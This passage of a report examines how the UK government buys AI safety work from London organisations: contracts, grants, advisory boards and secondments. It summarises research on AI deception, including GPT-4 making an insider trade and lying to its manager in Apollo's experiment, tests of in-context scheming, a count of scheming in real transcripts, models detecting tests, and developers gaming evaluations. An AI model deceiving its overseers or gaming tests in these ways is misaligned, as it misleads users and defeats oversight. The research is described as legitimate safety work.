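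Prolific's price is harder to interpret. DSIT wanted about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 participants for four hours each, and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants for 10 to 90 minutes. That comes to between 19,000 and 76,000 hours of participant time. At £5 million, each hour would cost between £66 and £260, including the platform and recruitment. Either many of the participants are specialists, or £5 million is a limit that AISI doesn't expect to reach.

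### What the notices leave out

An award value is the amount promised or the maximum payable, so the amount DSIT finally paid can be lower. Matching the contracts to DSIT's monthly lists of its larger payments would give a better total, but the lists would show only the intermediaries, Smarter Society and Capgemini, and not the people who built the tests.

Faculty's total is incomplete because DSIT redacted the price of the order it placed in December 2024. If that order was worth as much as the one in January 2024, the total would be more than 50% higher.

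AISI's ambitions go well beyond the purchases in the table. In January 2025, DSIT announced that it was considering a three-year purchasing arrangement for frontier AI research worth £19.5 million (Find Tender, *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, 2025). It asked to hear from suppliers in nine areas, including cyber misuse, autonomous systems, and persuasion and deception. The last would have suited Apollo. However, the notice only invited suppliers to a meeting and did not oblige DSIT to buy anything. At the end of 2025, DSIT was still using the older list of suppliers for RAND Europe's contract (Contracts Finder, 2026).

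### The eleven partners of 2023

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce announced that it had 11 partner organisations (DSIT, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). Comparing that list with the award notices shows which partnerships certainly involved a contract.

| Partner | Announced | Awards in the partner's name |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, Centre for AI Safety, Collective Intelligence Project, Redwood Research | September 2023 | None in the table of awards |
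| RAND | September 2023 | None until its European arm won £348,959 in December 2025 |
| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Three, worth £826,400 |
| Faculty | October 2023 | Three, worth £1,840,430 |
| Advai | October 2023 | One, worth £122,870 |
| Gryphon Scientific | October 2023 | Two, worth £445,263 |
| Apollo Research, OpenMined | 30 October 2023 | None in the table of awards |

Four of the 11 had contracts in 2023, and two of those were London firms, Faculty and Advai. Faculty started work on 5 September and Advai on 25 September, before IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported their partnerships as new on 20 October. So the government sometimes used "partner" to mean a supplier that had already started work.

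The word may have meant something looser for the other partners. In the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, the Taskforce said it would be "engaging" with Redwood Research, a Californian AI safety group, whereas it planned a "deep collaboration" with Trail of Bits, which it was paying. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for AI governance, was to help develop infrastructure for safety research across governments. That could have been an unpaid joint project, or paid work that reached OpenMined by another route.

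Among the London organisations, this matters most for Apollo. The Taskforce said it had been working with Apollo on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, but did not say whether it had paid for the work. Even if Apollo did the work under the 2024 contract for test tasks, DSIT's payment lists would probably name Rethink Priorities, Apollo's fiscal sponsor at the time. The most useful evidence would be accounts from Rethink Priorities that separate Apollo's income from its own. Apollo's company accounts might help less, since British law lets small companies leave income out of their published accounts.

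### Apollo's demonstration at Bletchley

On the first day of the summit, in November 2023, the Taskforce showed visitors ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Apollo's contribution, on loss of control, showed a model that broke a rule under pressure and then lied about it.

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), all at Apollo, describe the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a share trader at an invented company, with simulated messages and a simulated market. The model could write out its reasoning in a scratchpad that it had reason to think its manager would not read.

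The researchers then added pressure. The manager told the model that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, the model's search for safer trades failed, and a colleague predicted a downturn. Then a trader at another company told it about a merger that was not yet public. The model could buy the shares, but it knew that management disapproved of insider trading.

GPT-4 made the illegal trade in about three-quarters of the runs. In about nine in ten of those, it hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. When the manager then asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand, it kept lying in about nine in ten of the runs where it had already lied. Together, these figures imply that the model traded on the tip and lied about it twice in roughly six runs in ten.

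The result was worth showing to ministers because nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Illegal trades became less common, however, when the researchers took away the scratchpad, reduced the pressure or told the model more firmly not to break the law. The researchers had also designed the scenario to tempt the model, so the percentages don't estimate how often a trading system in real use would behave this way. But they are good evidence that a widely used 2023 model could deceive its user without being told to.

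Meinke and colleagues at Apollo later tested six newer models in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) and found that five would hide their actions or intentions to pursue a goal in at least one test. In the same year, Balesni and colleagues at Apollo, AISI and other groups published *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which sets out what a developer would have to show before claiming that its model was not secretly working against it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Apollo therefore supplied AISI with tests and also worked with its staff on how to interpret the results.

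### Faculty and Advai: testing models and safeguards

IT Security Guru reported that Faculty's first job was to study how much a language model could help someone with bad intentions but little skill, and how future systems might change this. The Taskforce planned to use the findings of its October 2023 partners in discussions at the summit.

The contract of January 2024 covered four subjects, which DSIT listed on Contracts Finder (2024) without explaining them. "Multi modal models" are systems that handle images or sound as well as text. A "jailbreaking pipeline" is presumably software that automatically produces and tries out many jailbreaks. "Spear-phishing" is sending a deceptive message tailored to one person, which AI could make much cheaper. "Bio data obfuscation" is less clear, but it may mean disguising dangerous biological information, either to test whether a model's filters still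 detect it or to keep it from people who would misuse it.

By late 2024 Faculty was working for AISI's Safeguards team. Its work included mapping the parts of certain commercial AI systems that an attacker could reach, the methods an attacker might use and the defences in place. AISI would use the results to build threat models, which describe who might attack a system and how. The results could also help AISI decide where to test, but someone would still have to run the tests.

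A contract with Pattern Labs from the same period shows more of what the testing involved. The American firm was to supply working code for new attacks on frontier models, defences against them, and experiments to measure both, for almost £460,000. Its researchers met someone from AISI every week. They also had to write sets of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for malicious code (PublicTechnology). Faculty's safeguards work cost less, at just under £300,000 over nearly five months, and mainly produced knowledge about existing systems rather than new tools.

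Much less is public about Advai. It received £122,870 for eight weeks' research on "a unique capability", according to Contracts Finder (2023). Given its usual business, Advai probably tested how models or their safeguards fail, and the October 2023 announcement fits this. But DSIT did not state which models Advai examined or what it had to deliver. The table shows no later contract with Advai. AISI may have been dissatisfied, it may have hired its own people to do the same work, or Advai may have preferred its defence customers.

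### Arcadia Impact: looking after Inspect Evals

AISI launched Inspect Evals in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire described it as dozens of open-source evaluations on subjects from coding and mathematics to cybersecurity. By September 2025 it had more than 90.

The collection needs constant maintenance because researchers usually write evaluation code for a single paper and then move on. When the software a test depends on changes, the test can crash or, worse, keep running and give wrong scores. Arcadia's engineers check tests that volunteers send in, fix bugs and answer users, and an urgent request from a high-profile user sometimes needs an answer within about a day. In *Inspect Evals*, its appeal for money on the funding website Manifund, Arcadia acknowledged that some users didn't trust the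 tests enough to skip their own checks, which duplicated work the collection was supposed to save.

AISI pays for most of this work. Arcadia has had contracts with it since January 2025 and valued the work delivered by about September at roughly £110,000, though its first contract also covered other tasks. It expected another £53,000 for September to November, which would bring the total to about £163,000 in eleven months, more than Advai received in 2023. A government contract of this size would normally have an award notice, but there seems to be none in Arcadia's name. Arcadia's work began while Smarter Society and Capgemini were handling AISI's money for evaluations, so the first payments may have come through one of them, although there is no public record of this.

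The collection was growing, and Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from one and a half. It ended up with 1.2 because of AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to include 20 per cent VAT in the price. Arcadia calculated that answering users on time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week, and it was on course to have fewer than 45. It had also been paying some contractors out of its own budget, so a small nonprofit was subsidising a service that AISI's own researchers used in their daily work.

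Arcadia asked for $50,000 to cover the gap, and donors on Manifund provided it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, contributed $10,000 from a budget that Manifund had given him to distribute, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. The money would bring Arcadia's budget for the three months to about £90,000, with AISI paying 59 per cent. Hobbhahn and Nanda both thought a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn suggested that the work deserved hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, far more than AISI was paying.

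## Who in London receives the government's research grants?

Universities lead most of the London projects that AISI is known to have funded with grants. AISI has run three grant programmes since 2024: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. It named all 20 projects that won Systemic AI Safety Grants, and London organisations lead five or six of them. None of those organisations is an independent AI safety group such as Apollo Research or Arcadia Impact.

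### What a grant recipient agrees to

When AISI offers a grant, it publishes a broad question instead of a specification. For the Alignment Project, it asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It was also open to ideas outside its list of priority research areas.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still had a lot of influence over the projects. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance to the fund's aims, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and a team able to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant had about four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI, who could advise on its scope, methods and budget. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that judged the final version.

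Grant recipients keep more rights to their work than Faculty did under its December 2024 order. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), Alignment Project recipients own their results but must give the project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. A nonprofit could therefore sell its tests to other clients but couldn't stop the project from sharing them. AISI decides any limits on publication case by case.

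If a recipient can't finish a project, it has to tell AISI, which holds a formal review. The funders may then stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless the recipient has good reasons. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. AISI also expects regular progress reports, usually with a monthly call.

The grants cover all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration. Arcadia had a worse deal for Inspect Evals and paid some contractors out of its own budget. But AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, as it paid Faculty, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

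Recipients cannot spend the money on lobbying or training, so the London Initiative for Safe AI could not have used a grant to run courses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience could still have applied to do policy research, because AISI welcomed non-technical proposals.

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 also restricts who can receive a grant. An applicant that counts as an "enterprise", because it sells goods or services in a market, can't receive one if it has already had more than £315,000 in grants of this type over three financial years. AISI told nonprofits that the limit generally would not apply to them, but it could apply to a nonprofit that sells evaluations to AI companies.

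### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

"Systemic" safety means protecting the hospitals, markets, transport networks and other systems that use AI, as well as making the models safer. The government announced the programme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. AISI opened it to applicants from universities, industry and civil society that October and named the winners in April 2025.

Each project could receive up to £200,000 for about a year's work. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, gives the programme's total budget as £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase. The £4 million figure fits the announced awards, since 20 grants of £200,000 would total that amount.

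The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, which an expert panel then assessed, chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, led the assessment, but AISI made the final choice and published the list of recipients in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

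These are the projects with a London organisation in the lead, if the first organisation listed is the leader:

| Lead organisation | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| King's College London, with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics | University | Skills that workers need to use AI-controlled machines safely |
| King's College London | University | How groups of AI agents cooperate |
| Queen Mary University of London | University | Helping workplaces deal with AI's wider risks |
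| Imperial College London | University | Running AI models so that users' data stays confidential |
| The Alan Turing Institute | National institute | AI-made disinformation during security incidents, and how to prevent public disorder |
| Newtons Tree | Company | Using language models in medical care, and supervising them |

Six of the projects appear to be led from London, though Newtons Tree's location is uncertain because AISI's list doesn't give addresses. With grants of up to £200,000 each, the six could have received at most £1.2 million, or 30 per cent of the first phase's funding. London leads more projects than any other city, followed by Oxford with three and Edinburgh with two. University College London is also a partner in a Southampton-led project on AI systems that work out where a photograph was taken.

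Newtons Tree is the only independent organisation among the six, and its project is about medicine. Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects on the whole list. The other three leaders are Newtons Tree, the Alan Turing Institute and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

The selection process may have favoured universities, because EPSRC mostly funds academic research and probably recruited many of its reviewers from universities. The programme's subject also mattered, as it was a poor match for Apollo's work on deception but a good one for the Ada Lovelace Institute. AISI did not name the unsuccessful applicants, so the Ada Lovelace Institute may have applied and been rejected, or never applied.

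### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund, which AISI launched in March 2025, looked like a better opportunity for safety nonprofits. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* says it pays for work on safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the fund's budget at £5 million.

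According to its *Grants* page, the UK AI Security Institute offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and a decision about eight to ten weeks after an application, much faster than for the capture-the-flag contract. Academic institutions and nonprofits from any country could apply, but companies such as Faculty and Advai could not.

At those prices the budget would pay for 25 to 100 projects, but there seems to be no public list of recipients. A London nonprofit may well have won a grant without appearing in the records that outsiders usually search. DSIT last edited its two notices for the fund in October 2025, when both were still marked as closed rather than awarded.

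DSIT also made the fund harder for nonprofits to find. Its July notice lists the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized companies but not for voluntary, community and social enterprises (Contracts Finder, 2025). That is nearly the reverse of AISI's own rules, and a charity that filtered its search by this field would have missed the fund. DSIT had made the same mistake in March. Both notices also give 1 April 2026 as the start and end date, so someone probably filled in the form without much care.

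### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger. AISI announced it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, and offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before. The new fund was worth about $20 million, though AISI planned to spread it over projects of up to two years. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

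The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of those submitted. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum grant from either of the other programmes.

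AISI described three of the winners in its announcement, and none is in London. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives that could keep AI systems under control. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

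Another grant went to Germany, where the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced that DSIT would pay five of its researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Models that can tell may behave well only during the test. Four examples out of 60 are too few to show London's share, but AISI's announcement links to the full list of awardees.

The Alignment Project was also open to independent researchers. AISI offered to match them with a host organisation, which would sign the agreement and receive the money. A London researcher's grant could therefore appear under the host's name, just as Apollo's early income may have gone through Rethink Priorities.

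London groups that missed the first round may have to wait a while for another. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but applications were still closed in August, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was "unlikely" that year. It did expect to offer more "academic" grants. If only academic institutions can apply for those, independent nonprofits could lose one of the few grant programmes open to them on the same terms as universities.

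### Who sets the priorities when companies help to pay?

At the launch, AISI's partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research funder CIFAR, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Two other British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, also joined. Amazon contributed up to £5 million of computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

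OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government institute were among those that had joined the coalition by February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million that AISI raised after the launch.

AISI has the most control over what the fund pays for, because it wrote the questions and its research sponsors rejected about seven in eight of the short first-stage applications. More than half of the applicants who reached the final stage won a grant. AISI had planned to take one week over the first stage, perhaps because it did not expect 800 applications. A London group therefore had to convince AISI's own researchers with a short written pitch before any outside panel would see its full proposal.

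At the final stage, each of the other funders may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms for the money it gives. Only some will fund companies, which may have to give up equity in return for venture capital. An applicant could therefore satisfy AISI and still depend on whether another funder likes the project. In theory, a company among the funders could use this stage to pick research that suits its own products.

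There is no evidence that a company has influenced which projects won. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its money would not affect the selection and would only let the fund support more approved teams. OpenAI also brought in another backer, Renaissance Philanthropy, to help administer its grant. This is reassuring, but it is OpenAI's own account, and AISI's announcement does not show which funder paid for which project.

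The project also has seven expert advisers who, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), "guide the direction and research focus". They include Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won a grant, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has a grant from one of the project's backers, Schmidt Sciences. These ties do not show that an adviser helped to choose a winner, since separate panels judged the proposals and AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest. But AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had handled Bengio's two roles.

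AI companies also help fund research in London without going through the government. Apollo received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. It will use the money to build monitors that look for signs of scheming in AI agents without access to the agents' inner workings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the total for Apollo and ten other recipients at more than $5 million, or about $455,000 each on average.

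## How do London's policy groups and staff on loan advise the government?

London's policy groups give the government much of their advice for free, because donors pay for the groups' time. Ministers and officials also take advice from expert boards, people on loan and staff hired from the field.

| Route | How it works | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned research | A public body funds a study and receives the findings | The government, through a contract or grant |
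| Consultation response | A ministry publishes proposals and anyone may reply | The group replying |
| Committee evidence | MPs or peers ask for written or spoken evidence | The group giving it |
| Advisory board | Officials ask chosen experts to meet and comment | Often not published |
| Secondment | An employer lends someone to a ministry for a fixed time | Either employer, or both |
| Job move | Someone leaves one employer for another | The new employer |

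The unpaid routes suit groups with steady funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for instance, published proposals for strengthening the government's 2023 plans for AI regulation, and later a statement on ministers' reply to the consultation.

The break-up of DSIT made it harder to know whom to advise. Research funding is now in the business department, online safety is in the culture department, and AI strategy and AISI are in the Cabinet Office. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes equally complicated reporting lines at the new AI Taskforce, which reports to both the AI minister, Narayan, and the Cabinet Secretary, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister.

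AISI's own advice can reach the prime minister much faster. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham read its directors' main conclusion to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. An outside group that convinces AISI's staff may therefore get its views to the prime minister without meeting him.

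### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's priorities include frontier AI regulation, the misuse of models that anyone can download, and how ministries should coordinate when something goes wrong, according to a copy of its AI page on Longterm Wiki. In February 2026 it published advice on how the government could manage the risk of losing control of AI systems.

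AISI has paid for at least one of the Centre's studies through the Challenge Fund. The grant was probably between £50,000 and £200,000, the fund's usual range. The Centre isn't listed as a supplier in the award notices, and there is no public sign that AISI paid for its policy advice.

The study is about scheming, the kind of hidden goal-seeking that Apollo tests for. Researchers had mostly looked for it in invented situations, such as Apollo's simulated share-trading company. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for it in real use through open-source intelligence, the gathering of evidence from public material. They identified 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts of AI systems at work, about one in every 263, and the incidents became 4.9 times as frequent over the study period.

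The one in 263 figure doesn't measure how often AI systems scheme. People choose which conversations to make public, and a chatbot that lies to its user is more interesting to post than one that completes a routine task. The rise is also hard to interpret, because more people may have been using AI agents for long tasks or sharing the results. Readers can't always tell from a transcript whether a system hid something on purpose or made a mistake and described it badly.

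Even so, this was a sensible purchase for AISI. Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to deceive people, but not whether anyone has encountered the behaviour outside the laboratory. Several hundred public cases are decent evidence that people have. A running count could also give officials early warning of a new problem. The Centre has an interest in the answer, since more scheming would strengthen its case for government action, but much of the evidence came from public sources, so outsiders can check it.

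### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation pays the Ada Lovelace Institute's core costs, but the institute has also taken government money for particular projects, including a study of how well evaluations work. According to the institute's project page, *Evaluation of foundation models*, the culture ministry's research programme funded the study through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which also supplied the initial hypotheses and said what outputs it wanted. The institute said the findings were not the ministry's views.

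The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own that a product built on a model is safe. Its researchers reviewed published work and spoke to experts at AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. A public funder had helped to frame the study, which cast doubt on evaluations, the method at the centre of the government's AI safety policy.

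The institute had already applied the argument to AISI in May 2024, in an article that drew on the unfinished study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). It made three criticisms of the tests:

- Developers can game them, by training a model on the test questions or by choosing the tests that flatter it.
- A developer can change a product after the test, and even a small change may undo a safeguard. AISI could test one version while the public uses another.
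- A model's safety depends on where and how people use it. Regulators can judge a cancer drug because they know what it is for, but a general-purpose model could end up in almost any product.

The article also described AISI's access as weak. Three of the four main developers had reportedly not given it their latest models before release. Where AISI had access, it could usually only send prompts to a model and read the replies, without seeing the training data.

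The institute wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries and test AI products in the places where people use them. It also wanted laws that would let AISI and regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block unsafe releases. It warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that fees on industry might have to cover some of this cost.

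The third criticism has held up best. AISI later partly addressed it by paying for studies of people using models, through Imperial College Projects and Prolific, but neither purchase covered testing a finished product in a hospital or a bank. The complaint about access is more dated, because AISI has tested many more models since then. The Trump administration was responsible for AISI's temporary loss of access to the newest American models in 2026, so a British law forcing companies to cooperate might not have helped.

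The government seems not to have replied directly to the article in public. The AI Security Institute has made a general concession by calling evaluations "a new and rapidly evolving science". The Systemic AI Safety Grants partly address the third criticism, but the government announced them only days after the article came out, too soon for them to be a reply. Ministers have been clearer about legal powers. Baroness Lloyd's answer in October 2025 showed that they want existing regulators to do most of the regulating.

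Two years after *Safety first?*, the institute broadened its complaint. It warned that the government was bringing AI into public services without good ways to tell whether its oversight was working, according to *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026). It argued that policymakers had written plenty of principles and voluntary commitments but paid much less attention to their effects.

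### Advisory boards

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named the first seven members of its expert advisory board.

| Member | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Head of Mila in Montreal |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formerly at OpenAI |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
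| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Chair of ARIA and co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which backs start-ups |

No board member came from a London AI safety group, and three of the seven were national security officials. Christiano was the member closest to the Taskforce's outside partners, because his organisation then included ARC Evals, whose partnership the Taskforce announced in the same report. No award notice lists a payment to ARC Evals. The Taskforce did not say whether it paid the board members.

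Bengio was still on the board in mid-2026, after the government had hired Mila to employ the writers of the International AI Safety Report.

Civil society has a clearer place on a newer panel that covers the government's own use of AI. The Government Digital Service's Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met in March 2026. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, chairs it. Tennison (2026), *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, explains that the panel advises teams on particular projects, including AI tutors for schoolchildren, and can advise ministers on buying AI systems. She had seen public bodies struggle to test language models without a set of questions and good answers to compare against. This is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's point about testing AI where people use it. The panel is a pilot, so it may not last.

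### People on loan

The best-known loan to the Taskforce came from the Collective Intelligence Project, which is not a London group. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, worked on tests of AI's social effects, and the Taskforce didn't say who paid them during that time. The Taskforce also let academics keep their university posts. Yarin Gal became its research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford.

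DSIT later ran a formal fellowship for outside experts. Its 2025–26 call for applicants sought mid- to late-career people for a 12-month part-time secondment inside a policy team. Fellows kept their existing jobs, according to Government Transformation's *Government seeks top tech talent to drive AI reform*. A small nonprofit would find it harder than a university or a large company to spare a senior person for part of every week.

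Other loans were less formal. The main account of them is openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, from March 2026. The Tony Blair Institute is a policy institute and consultancy that the former prime minister set up in London. It is far larger than the safety groups and mostly wants governments to adopt more AI.

In November 2024 the institute seconded a senior policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, to DSIT for 11 months and paid for the secondment. According to his LinkedIn profile, he advised on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan for expanding the use of AI. The institute told openDemocracy that the secondment was public knowledge and that Westgarth had announced it at the time.

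Accounts differ on who employed Laura Gilbert while she advised DSIT. Until January 2025 she had run the government's AI incubator, a team that builds tools for public services. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute hired her and sent her back to DSIT, which might have got round the rules on former civil servants lobbying old colleagues. Gilbert said she went back for a short handover while her team moved into DSIT, on loan from the Ellison Institute of Technology, an Oxford research organisation founded by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* also describes her as an Ellison Institute employee, who spent one day a week at the Tony Blair Institute and another at DSIT. Whichever body employed her, she was advising the department while working for organisations with an interest in its AI policy.

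Faculty's staff loans matter most here because Faculty was also AISI's largest London testing supplier. During the 2024 election campaign, it lent someone to Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, for one day a week over two months. Labour declared the help as a donation worth £36,000, or about £4,000 a day. Kyle became technology secretary after the election, and in October 2024 Faculty placed a mid-level employee in his department for four months. openDemocracy could not establish whether the same person filled both roles.

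DSIT awarded Faculty the £298,630 contract for AISI's safeguards work on 16 October 2024, the same month that the secondment began, and placed another order with the firm that December. There is no evidence that the person on loan had any part in either purchase, and in a department that large they may never have met the buyers. But the government wouldn't tell openDemocracy what the person did, so outsiders can't rule out their involvement. openDemocracy also pointed to Faculty's growing public business, including contracts worth £6 million and £4.5 million, but these came from the education and housing ministries, so they are weak evidence that a loan to DSIT won the firm work.

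Companies can also pay for advisers indirectly. Horton (2026), in *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships*, reported that Meta had given $1 million for AI fellows, and that the Alan Turing Institute would place them in government for a year. They were to build open-source tools for uses including transport and national security. Meta publishes models that others can download and adapt, so it could gain if the government got used to building on them.

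### People who change jobs

Senior staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) have mostly come from companies, universities and government. In June 2026 it listed an interim director from GCHQ, a chief technology officer who had led OpenAI's governance team, and two research leaders who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, had worked in Downing Street and, before that, as a researcher at the Institute for Government, a London think tank. He later oversaw both AISI and the policy of promoting AI, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

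The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described staff from the intelligence agencies and academia. The institute writes on its website that its technical staff have worked in industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, but it doesn't name the nonprofits. In 2023 the Taskforce was more specific, saying its researchers had experience at Microsoft, DeepMind and three Californian research groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

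None of these sources records a named person moving between AISI and Apollo, Arcadia Impact or another London safety group. Such moves have probably happened, since the organisations are in the same city and need similar skills. A published list of researchers' previous and next employers would show how often people move.

In the best-documented recent departure, Jade Leung, the former OpenAI governance lead, gave up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would stay on as AISI's vice-chair and advise the AI Taskforce on security, while taking a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, an American policy institute at Stanford University. This keeps her knowledge available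 to the government but gives her a second employer with its own views on policy.

### Is outside advice worth the risk?

In June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join two months earlier. The Bletchley summit was five months away, which was too soon to train enough officials, and few experienced researchers would have left secure jobs for a government team that had barely started. The only quick way to get the knowledge was to borrow staff and ask known experts to sit on a board. The government still defends the practice on these grounds. Its spokesperson told openDemocracy that it would "make no apologies" for bringing in expertise, and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to everyone on loan.

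The objection is that the people who know most about AI often gain from what the government decides. Jim Killock, who runs the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, told openDemocracy that the loans would help lock Britain into "permanent rent extraction by Big Tech", meaning the country would keep paying foreign companies for systems it couldn't replace. His criticism fits the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute better than the safety groups, which have no software to sell to ministries. But safety groups may gain more grants and influence if officials come to share their worries. The next section covers whether that happened in 2023.

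Secondments are the riskiest of these routes because they can hide an adviser's interests. A minister reading a consultation response from the Ada Lovelace Institute can see who wrote it and allow for the author's views, but someone on loan may draft the minister's own briefing, which carries only the department's name. The Faculty loan is the hardest to defend because the government kept the person's work private while it was buying from Faculty.

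AISI also depends much less on borrowed researchers to understand a model than it did in 2023, because it now has plenty of technical staff of its own. It could lose that advantage quickly. After the break-up of DSIT, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

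## Did government demand move these organisations towards testing and policy?

The claim is that London's AI safety organisations do more testing and policy work than they would have done without the British government as a customer. Nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, but outsiders can check some of the claim's consequences. If government demand shaped the organisations' agendas, we should find that:

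- an organisation's aims changed after it began dealing with the government, and weren't already changing;
- when the government changed what it asked for, the organisations changed their subjects too;
- similar organisations without this customer moved less.

A close match between what the government wants and what a supplier does isn't evidence for or against the claim that the government influenced the supplier. DSIT looked for suppliers that already had the skills it needed, so a supplier could match without having changed. Founders may also set up an organisation because they expect a government to want its work soon, in which case demand shapes the organisation before any money arrives.

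### Apollo's aims from 2023 to 2026

Apollo Research is the easiest organisation to check because it published its aims at the start and has updated them several times. It announced its launch on 29 May 2023, a month after the government announced the taskforce and five months before Apollo and the government announced a partnership. It called itself an "evals research organization" and split its agenda into behavioural evaluations and interpretability, which is research into how a model's inner workings produce its outputs. It also planned to audit AI companies' models as an outside party and to help policymakers draft rules on auditing.

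| Date | Testing | Interpretability | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Plans tests for deception, and audits for AI companies | One of the two halves of the research agenda | Plans to help draft auditing rules |
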